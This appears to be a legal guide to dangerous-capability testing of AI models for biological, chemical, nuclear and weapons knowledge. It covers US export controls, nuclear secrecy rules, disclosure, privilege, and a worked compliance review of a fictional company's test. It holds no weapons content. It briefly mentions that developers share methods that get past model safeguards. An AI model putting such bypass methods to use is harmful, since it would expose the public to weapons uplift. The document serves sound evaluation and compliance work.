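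The department's rule on nuclear secrets, Part 1045, applies to private testers as well as officials. eCFR's *Subpart A—Introduction*, current to 6 August 2026, covers any person who generates material that might contain Restricted Data. A later part of the rule on eCFR requires the holder to protect the material at the highest level of secrecy it might have, date it and mark it as a working paper. A person trained to classify documents must review a working paper that contains Restricted Data before it leaves the group that created it, or if the group keeps it for more than 180 days.

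An ordinary AI company cannot fully comply with these requirements, because it has no approved storage for secret documents and no such classifier. Keeping one copy on a disconnected machine in a locked room would reduce the risk, but the room would still not be an approved facility. The company should therefore contact the department promptly and not treat the 180 days as time to decide.

The rule is unclear about the file's status in the meantime. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, but under the rule's definitions, new information within the subject of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the Director of the department's Office of Classification decides. The drafters may have had government work in mind, but the wording isn't limited to it, so a tester should treat the answer as secret while waiting. The final decision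 may still favour the tester. Under eCFR's *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the Director cannot classify new information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to, and must consider whether publication would benefit the public.

Anyone can write to the Director with a question about classification policy, and the Director tries to reply within 60 days. Under the rule, nobody will face retribution for asking, but this protection doesn't cover anything the tester did beforehand, such as emailing the model's answer to a friend. The tester should ask how to submit a document that may contain Restricted Data, without including the suspected secret in the letter. Sixty days is too long to wait in an emergency, so a company that already works with the National Nuclear Security Administration should call its contact there.

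The penalties for breaking the procedure itself seem limited. Conduct that causes someone to misclassify information can lead to civil and criminal penalties. Other violations may lead to administrative sanctions such as a reprimand, which would have little effect on an independent researcher. Disclosing the information can still be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act.

A reviewer should check that Part 1045 is still in force. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made it expire after five years unless officials extended it. The department withdrew that measure on 9 July 2026 after objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal could still introduce the expiry date. Expiry would remove Part 1045's procedures, but the offences in the Act would still apply.

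### Reporting a possible export violation

If a foreign colleague has already seen controlled information, the company has to decide whether to make a voluntary disclosure, which means reporting its own possible violation. The table compares the EAR with ITAR, using the text of the Department of State's *Part 127—Violations and Penalties*.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | Office of Export Enforcement at BIS | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls at the State Department |
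| First notice | As soon as possible after finding a significant violation | Immediately after finding a violation |
| Full account | Within 180 days | Within 60 days |
| Effect of reporting | Counts in the company's favour | May count in the company's favour |
| Effect of staying silent | Counts against a firm that deliberately hides a significant violation | Counts against the company |

The company gets credit only if it reports before the government has learned of the problem and started an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorised the report, so the company gets no credit if an engineer calls BIS without that authorisation. Neither agency promises to keep the case from prosecutors.

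ITAR makes reporting compulsory if the information went to certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or to their citizens. If the recipient was the Iranian-born Canadian biologist from the earlier example, the company should therefore assume it has to report.

A possible crime needs a separate report to the Justice Department. On 30 March 2026 the department confirmed that its new self-disclosure policy covers export crimes, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. Mondaq's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* warns that telling only an export agency does not count as telling the Justice Department. In June the department declined to prosecute the German company Bosch over shipments to Huawei. Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure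 Works* reports that this was the National Security Division's first such decision under the policy. The decision is encouraging, but one case about shipped goods is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat an AI transcript.

If the company reports immediately, it may invite an investigation over a transcript that turns out not to be controlled. But it could lose its credit for reporting if it waits until it is certain. The first notice to BIS can be brief, so a company with good reason to suspect a significant violation can send one and finish its analysis later. Under SIU System's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions*, the American university's export director chooses the response in consultation with the university's lawyers. A small testing firm could do the same with an outside lawyer.

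### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of an investigation or trial if they were made to get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A tester's email asking a lawyer whether a transcript is export-controlled is normally privileged, but attaching the transcript does not make the transcript privileged. Sending controlled text to a foreign lawyer may also violate export controls, even if the communication is privileged.

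Having a law firm commission a test may not protect the whole test from disclosure in a lawsuit. US law gives some protection to documents prepared because of expected litigation. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though its law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway. A developer that tests its models before every release would have the same problem. It can more safely ask for a separate legal memo about the results.

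In EU competition investigations, the Court of Justice has held that legal privilege does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers. Whether that rule applies to investigations under the AI Act appears unsettled, so a developer may want outside lawyers to write its most sensitive advice. A developer that reports a violation to any government should include the facts but not the legal advice, because sharing the advice may end the privilege.

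### What developers publish and withhold

Developers usually publish a judgement about the danger and some test results, but not the most dangerous answers. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had called the same conclusion "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and said that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

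Readers can learn a lot about the risk from these statements without learning how to make anything. Anthropic has published even less about its nuclear tests. Academic authors also withhold material, as Li and colleagues did with the most sensitive WMDP questions.

Publishing the tests behind a judgement lets outsiders challenge it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion about expert help and pointed out that, as far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test of this ability dated from May 2026. The date matters because models improve within months, and a one-line assurance of safety would not have revealed it.

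### How a decision to publish affects export control

Before publication, someone other than the authors should check every quotation, correction, screenshot and data file against the laws that apply to the test. If a paper may contain Restricted Data, the Energy Department must review it first.

Under the EAR, information can count as published before it appears in print. An author may send a manuscript to co-authors, editors and reviewers, including foreign ones, if the author intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. Any part the author decides to withhold loses that protection. Suppose a team in Boston submits a paper to a British journal and leaves out the dangerous transcripts. The paper is probably outside export control, but if the editor asks for the transcripts to check the scores, sending them may require a licence.

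This creates an awkward incentive to publish everything, because doing so could put the information outside the EAR, while responsibly withholding some of it leaves that part controlled. A team should not publish dangerous text to avoid a licensing rule. Publication could break other laws, and the EAR's exclusion for published information has exceptions. For example, posting certain printable gun files online does not make them "published" under the EAR.

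ITAR is stricter about publication. The State Department's position has been that people need authorisation before they put technical data in the public domain. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, an American group, to take printable gun files off its website while officials decided whether ITAR controlled them. A tester who publishes without authorisation could challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, but may have to do so in court.

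### Openness and withholding

Openness lets other researchers repeat a test, find mistakes in it and compare models fairly. Without the questions and answers, they cannot tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a badly written test. Companies also have a commercial interest in calling their models safe, so readers have good reason to want more than a summary.

The case for withholding is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous answer once it is published, and a confirmed answer key may help people who could not have produced it. Published material can also end up in other models' training data. The pathogen-data framework by Bloomfield and colleagues cites evidence that leaving viral data out of training made two biological models worse at tasks involving viruses. In one case, further training on sequences from human viruses improved the model's predictions about them. This is good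 evidence that specialised data can matter, but it concerns genetic sequences, not written answers. Publishing a few hundred questions would probably do more to spoil the test than to make future models more capable, because those models could memorise the questions.

Readers can judge a test much better if they know its method, its scores, the experts' qualifications and the reasons for the conclusion, and these details rarely help anyone build a weapon. Most of the danger comes from the models' raw answers. A team can publish the details and let a small number of qualified outsiders check the raw answers. Publishing scores can still carry some risk, because a ranking of models without safeguards could show an attacker which one to use.

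### Sharing with evaluators and other developers

A confidentiality agreement does not make an illegal transfer lawful. A contract with an outside evaluator should name the people who may see the material, the countries they may work in and the date when they must delete it. It should also state who will call the authorities if something goes wrong.

Evaluators need protection too, because a developer could use a safety review to remove embarrassing findings. The Energy Department's rule forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A contract could apply the same standard by letting the developer remove dangerous details but not change the evaluator's conclusions. It could also have an independent expert settle disputes.

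Developers also have reasons to warn each other, since a method that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another's. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement does not replace an export licence. A first warning can usually describe the type of weapon and how serious the problem is without including a transcript. If the other developer needs the prompt or the answer to fix its model, the two companies' lawyers can agree on which people may receive it. The companies should leave out prices and release plans, because sharing those with a competitor could break competition law.

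## A legal review of one test, worked through

This example uses an invented company based in San Francisco. It wants to test a model from 7 to 27 December 2026, before a planned release in January. Its staff have written 300 prompts: 120 on biology, 80 on chemistry, 60 on nuclear subjects and 40 on explosives and firearms. The model will answer each prompt ten times, producing 3,000 outputs. Software will grade them all and send the 240 it rates most detailed (8 percent) to human readers.

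Because of that selection, the readers will get the most dangerous answers. The other 2,760 will stay on the company's server, and staff who can open them may also count as possessing them.

### The completed record

The reviewer first records the people and materials as the company originally planned them.

| Person | Workplace | Nationality and status | Planned role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | San Francisco | US citizen | Head of safety; approves the test |
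| Keller | San Francisco | US citizen | Microbiologist; reads biology answers |
| Tran | San Francisco | Vietnamese citizen, US permanent resident | Chemist; reads chemistry answers |
| Marsh | San Francisco | US and British citizen | Engineer; runs the software and reads explosives answers |
| Gagnon | San Francisco | Canadian, on a work visa | Virologist; reads biology answers |
| Prado | San Francisco | Brazilian, on a work visa | Toxicologist; reads chemistry answers |
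| Pryce | London | British | Grader for all subjects |
| Moran | Sydney | Australian | Contractor and explosives specialist, using a personal laptop |

| Test material | Source | Planned storage | Who could open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts | Staff and Moran | Shared drive in California | All eight |
| Answer keys and marking guides | Subject experts | Shared drive; Moran's laptop | All eight |
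| 3,000 outputs | The model, running in California without its safeguards | Server in California; nightly backup in Sydney | All eight, and IT staff |
| Readers' comments on 240 outputs | The readers | The same server and backup | All eight, and IT staff |
| Logs | The testing software | The same server and backup | Marsh and IT staff |
| Final report | Boyd | Shared drive in California | All eight |

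The Sydney backup is the most urgent problem. If the model writes a printable gun design, the company could possess it in New South Wales within a day, even if Moran never opens it.

Marsh and Tran are both US persons under the export rules, Tran as a permanent resident. Marsh is also a UK national, so section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act applies to Marsh even in San Francisco. The record also leaves out the IT staff's nationalities, so the reviewer sends it back to be completed.

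### The laws each group of prompts engages

Of the 40 prompts in the last group, 25 are about explosives and 15 are requests for printable gun designs. The reviewer separates them because different laws apply to each.

| Prompts | Law engaged | Act | Fault element | Available protection | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | US export rules (EAR and ITAR) | Letting a foreign colleague read controlled know-how | None for civil penalties; wilfulness for a crime | Exclusions for public information; no EAR licence for some nationalities | Which regime covers a particular answer |
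| Biological, chemical and explosives | UK, section 58 | Pryce or Marsh possessing an answer useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of the kind of information | Reasonable excuse | No court appears to have considered an AI tester |
| Biological, chemical and explosives | Australia's federal offences of 2026 | Moran soliciting, opening or keeping weapon-making material | Recklessness about the nature of the material | Exception for reasonable research | Whether a company's pre-release test is scientific research |
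| Nuclear | US Atomic Energy Act, section 2274(b) | Passing on Restricted Data | Reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Keeping the answer private; government testing | Whether an answer is secret before the Energy Department decides |
| Explosives | US, section 842(p) | Teaching or distributing instructions | Intent that someone use them for violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | Nobody on the team has that intent or knowledge | Very little |
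| Firearms | New South Wales, section 51F | Holding a printable gun design on the backup or Moran's laptop | No gun-making purpose needed | State Attorney General's written approval | Whether computer code counts as a blueprint |

The table omits the American and British biological and chemical weapons statutes because this test produces only text. The reviewer notes the unresolved question about section 744.6, the US rule against supporting weapons work, and accepts the risk because nobody involved is developing a weapon.

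### Why the Canadian can read more than the Brazilian

Gagnon and Prado work in the same office, but under the EAR only Gagnon can read most of the sensitive biology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, as of 17 January 2026, requires a licence to share know-how for producing most listed pathogens, toxins and chemical-weapon precursors, except with members of the Australia Group. Canada is a member, but Brazil isn't. The 2021 edition of the Bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, lists Brazil as a member of only the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

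The exemption for biological know-how is fairly recent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) reports that the agency approved about 1,000 applications for such exports to Australia Group members in 2021 and denied none. The agency kept the licence requirement for two toxins, even for Canada. Its *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) identifies them as ricin and saxitoxin.

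The EAR tre ​ats Gagnon and Prado the same way for nuclear know-how, because Canada and Brazil both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A reviewer who marked Brazil "licence needed" would be wrong about that subject. But membership does not allow either of them to receive Restricted Data, and the reviewer still needs to check the Energy Department's separate rules on unclassified nuclear technology.

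Gagnon loses the advantage under ITAR. The Canadian exemption (FindLaw's text as of January 2025) mainly covers material "for end-use in Canada" by government bodies or registered Canadians, but Gagnon would use it in San Francisco. The exemption also excludes controlled information about biological agents, as Bloomfield and colleagues note.

The same division applies to Pryce and Moran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States* (2024) confirms that the UK and Australia belong to the Australia Group. Because of that membership, the EAR treats Pryce and Moran much like Gagnon. ITAR has an exemption for their countries, but the exclusions listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* cover chemical and biological agents, nuclear weapons articles, and directly related technical data.

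| Know-how | Gagnon (Canada) | Prado (Brazil) |
|---|---|---|
| EAR: producing most listed pathogens, toxins and precursors | No licence | Licence |
| EAR: producing ricin or saxitoxin | Licence | Licence |
| EAR: nuclear know-how controlled for suppliers' group members | No licence on that ground | No licence on that ground |
| ITAR: chemical or biological warfare agents | Authorisation | Authorisation |

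These answers can change during someone's employment. If Prado became a Portuguese citizen, Prado would move to Gagnon's column under the EAR, because Portugal is in the Australia Group.

### Why a licence would arrive too late

Suppose the company applied for its licences on the first day of the test.

| Processing time | Decision date | Days after the test ends |
|---|---|---|
| One month, the shortest realistic estimate | 6 January 2027 | 10 |
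| 43 days, the State Department's average | 19 January 2027 | 23 |
| 62 days, the Commerce Department's average in 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 42 |
| 90 days, the Commerce Department's limit | 7 March 2027 | 70 |

The State Department figure comes from an official's remarks, reported in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). The figure covers all kinds of military exports, so an unusual application about AI outputs could take longer. The department had returned more than a quarter of the South Korean applications without a decision, mostly because they were incomplete or the department needed more information. A company that cannot yet say what its model will write would probably face questions too.

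The Commerce Department's 62-day average comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, which describes it as well within the 90-day benchmark. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) compared it with an average of 38 days in 2023 and cited reports that the agency was holding some routine applications indefinitely. In a survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of exporters reported average waits of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses and relied on the companies' own figures, so it is more useful as a warning about bad cases than as an estimate of the usual wait.

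At the average processing speed, the company would have had to apply by 6 October to have a Commerce licence by 7 December. It should now apply for a multi-year licence so that Prado can help test the next model. Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed an export exception for approved testing organisations, but they suggest it might cover only people from specified low-risk countries, so it might not help Prado even if the government adopted it.

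If Pryce wrote a controlled correction in London and emailed it to San Francisco, the company might need a British licence, which would also take too long for the schedule. *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), from the British licensing office ECJU, reports that the office closed 91 percent of standard individual applications in its newer system within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks.

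### What the company decides

**Eighty biology prompts can run and 40 are restricted.** The 80 prompts ask about ordinary laboratory work and have published answers. If the 8 percent of outputs that go to human readers are spread evenly, 64 will come from these prompts. Keller checks each of them for controlled information before anyone else reads it, because an answer can include more than the prompt asked for. The other 40 prompts concern listed pathogens and toxins, so only Keller and Tran may read the answers. Gagnon may read an individual answer once Keller and the company's export lawyer have confirmed that ITAR does not apply to it and that it does not concern ricin or saxitoxin.

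**The company restricts all 80 chemistry prompts and seeks a licence for the next test.** Only Keller and Tran read the answers. This excludes Prado, the company's best toxicologist, and the report has to state that limitation. The licence application covers know-how about precursors. Know-how about the warfare agents themselves would need a separate application to the State Department.

**The company redesigns 45 nuclear prompts and hands 15 to a government partner.** The 45 cover basic physics and civilian power reactors but leave out enrichment. The company rewrites them as multiple-choice questions drawn from published sources, so the model returns only letters. The other 15 concern weapon design and go to the National Nuclear Security Administration, with which the company has an agreement in this example. The company sends the agency a list of general subjects and asks how to deliver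 the draft questions. The team may not run these 15 questions itself, so if the agency can't finish by 27 December, Boyd must choose between delaying the release and proceeding without the result.

Under the State Department's 2014 *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, ITAR does not apply to nuclear technical data to the extent that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls its export. The reviewer checks that this wording is still in force and takes nuclear export questions to the Energy Department first.

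**For explosives and firearms, the company restricts 25 prompts and redesigns 15.** Keller and Tran read the explosives answers in San Francisco. Tran is a chemist but not an explosives specialist, so the grading will be less reliable than Moran's would have been. Moran could perhaps rely on Australia's research exception, but the company has no advice from an Australian lawyer and doesn't want to get it in a hurry, so it postpones Moran's contract. It rewrites the gun prompts as multiple-choice questions, which cannot produce a design file.

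The company also turns off the Sydney backup and deletes the prompts and keys already there. Marsh still runs the software but cannot open the restricted folder.

Human readers now get 180 outputs instead of 240, because the nuclear and gun questions no longer produce written answers. Of the 180 outputs, 116 are restricted. If each of these takes an hour, Keller and Tran each have 58 hours of reading, which they can do in three weeks. But the 8 percent is only a planning figure. If the software flags twice as many chemistry answers, they will need another qualified reader or more time.

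### The one-page approval

The approval must be short enough for the team to read before starting. It refers to the full record by number and repeats no weapons information.

| Approval 2026-14 | |
|---|---|
| Scope | The company may run 285 listed prompts on model version 4.2 from 7 to 27 December 2026: 120 biological, 80 chemical, 45 nuclear (multiple-choice only), 25 on explosives and 15 on firearms (multiple-choice only). Nobody may run the 15 nuclear weapon-design prompts. |
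| Purpose | To decide whether the model needs further safeguards before release. |
| Assumptions | The model runs in California without web search or other tools. All copies stay in California. The record of nationalities is correct and includes IT staff. The company has not signed the EU code of practice. The reviewer checked the laws on 5 December 2026. |
| Restricted folder | Keller and Tran only. Gagnon may read individual answers that Keller and the export lawyer have released. |
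| General biology folder | Keller, Tran, Marsh, Gagnon, Prado and Pryce, after Keller's check. |
| Scores only | Boyd. |
| No access | Moran, and IT staff without a recorded need. |
| Stop and call the lawyer if | An answer contains detailed nuclear weapon information or a printable gun design; an unlisted person opens the restricted folder; a file leaves California; someone seems to want to act on an answer; or a government agency contacts the company about the model. Nobody deletes or forwards the file first. |
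| Expiry | Permission to run prompts ends on 27 December 2026. Keller and Tran delete restricted outputs by 26 January 2027, unless the lawyer orders them to stop. |
| Changes that reopen the review | A new prompt, answer format, tool, model version, storage place or reader; a change in anyone's citizenship or immigration status; travel with test materials; a plan to publish or share results; a regulator's request for samples; or a change in a listed law. |
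| Signed | Boyd, for the company; the export lawyer, for the legal review. |

The expiry date is deliberately tight because New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the company extends the test by a week, the reviewer must check whether the Act applies.

Government action can also force the company to revisit the approval. A letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 would stop Gagnon, Prado and Pryce from using the model that day, while Keller and Tran could continue. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for government review before release, which the US government set up at about the same time. If the company joins it, officials may ask for outputs that must stay in one folder under this approval.

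### The same test at a university

Suppose a biologist at an accredited American university wants to run the same 300 prompts on a hosted model with two graduate students, one Canadian and one Brazilian. The biologist is a US citizen with no other nationality, and has no government contact and no legal department to consult.

The university may still have an export control office, and the biologist should consult it before writing any more prompts. RPI's *Export Controlled Materials*, guidance from an American university, tells staff to contact that office if they know an item will probably be used for chemical or biological weapons, because they will need a licence, a technology control plan or both. A safety test is not such a use, but the office can usually help decide whether a model's answer is controlled.

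Without that help, the safest plan is to cut the test until it needs no licence:

| Prompts | Decision |
|---|---|
| 80 on general biology | Run with written answers |
| 40 on listed pathogens and toxins | Turn into multiple-choice questions from published sources |
| 50 on industrial chemistry and precursors | Turn into multiple-choice questions from published sources |
| 30 on chemical warfare agents | Drop |
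| 45 on physics and civilian reactors | Turn into multiple-choice questions from published sources |
| 15 on nuclear weapon design | Drop |
| 40 on explosives and firearms | Drop |

This leaves 215 prompts. The biologist can publish the questions, answers and scores, which helps keep the work within the export exclusion for fundamental research. Both students can therefore work on the smaller test, although the biologist still reads each general biology answer before sharing it.

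Before starting, the biologist needs the developer's written agreement to the test and a one-page approval like the company's. A department head or ethics committee must sign the approval, which must also note who may hold the files.

The paper should claim only that the smaller test measures knowledge of published science. If the scores are high, the biologist can recommend that the developer run a fuller test with its own lawyers and government partners.

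### Errors a checker should look for

Someone who did not write the review should check it before anyone signs. These are the mistakes most likely to survive a first draft:

- **Relying on good intentions where the offence ignores purpose.** A safety motive is no defence to possessing a gun blueprint in New South Wales, and it does not prevent a civil export penalty.
- **Using one protection for several laws.** Gagnon's Australia Group advantage applies only to the EAR. It doesn't help under ITAR, and it would be irrelevant if Gagnon carried a transcript to London.
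- **Recording one nationality per person.** A reviewer who stopped at "US citizen" would have missed that section 58 applies to Marsh.
- **Counting only the answers people read.** The unread outputs are still on the server, and someone can probably open them.
- **Checking the office but not the backup.** This company has no office in New South Wales, but its files would have been there.
- **Assuming a wrong answer is harmless.** Australia's federal offences can cover instructions that would not work.
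- **Combining old and new versions of a rule.** The 2023 export rule identified ricin and saxitoxin as paragraphs 14 and 15 of the toxin list. A 2024 amendment moved them to 15 and 16. A checker who applied the old numbers to the current list would wrongly conclude that saxitoxin know-how needs no licence for Canada.
- **Treating an application as permission.** Prado cannot read the chemistry answers while the licence is pending, however likely approval seems.
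- **Taking past leniency as a forecast.** The Bureau of Industry and Security reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, against about $16 million in 2024, although its largest cases had nothing to do with AI transcripts.
- **Approving the test but not the storage.** If the approval has no deletion date, the team may still hold the answers after its reason for keeping them has gone.
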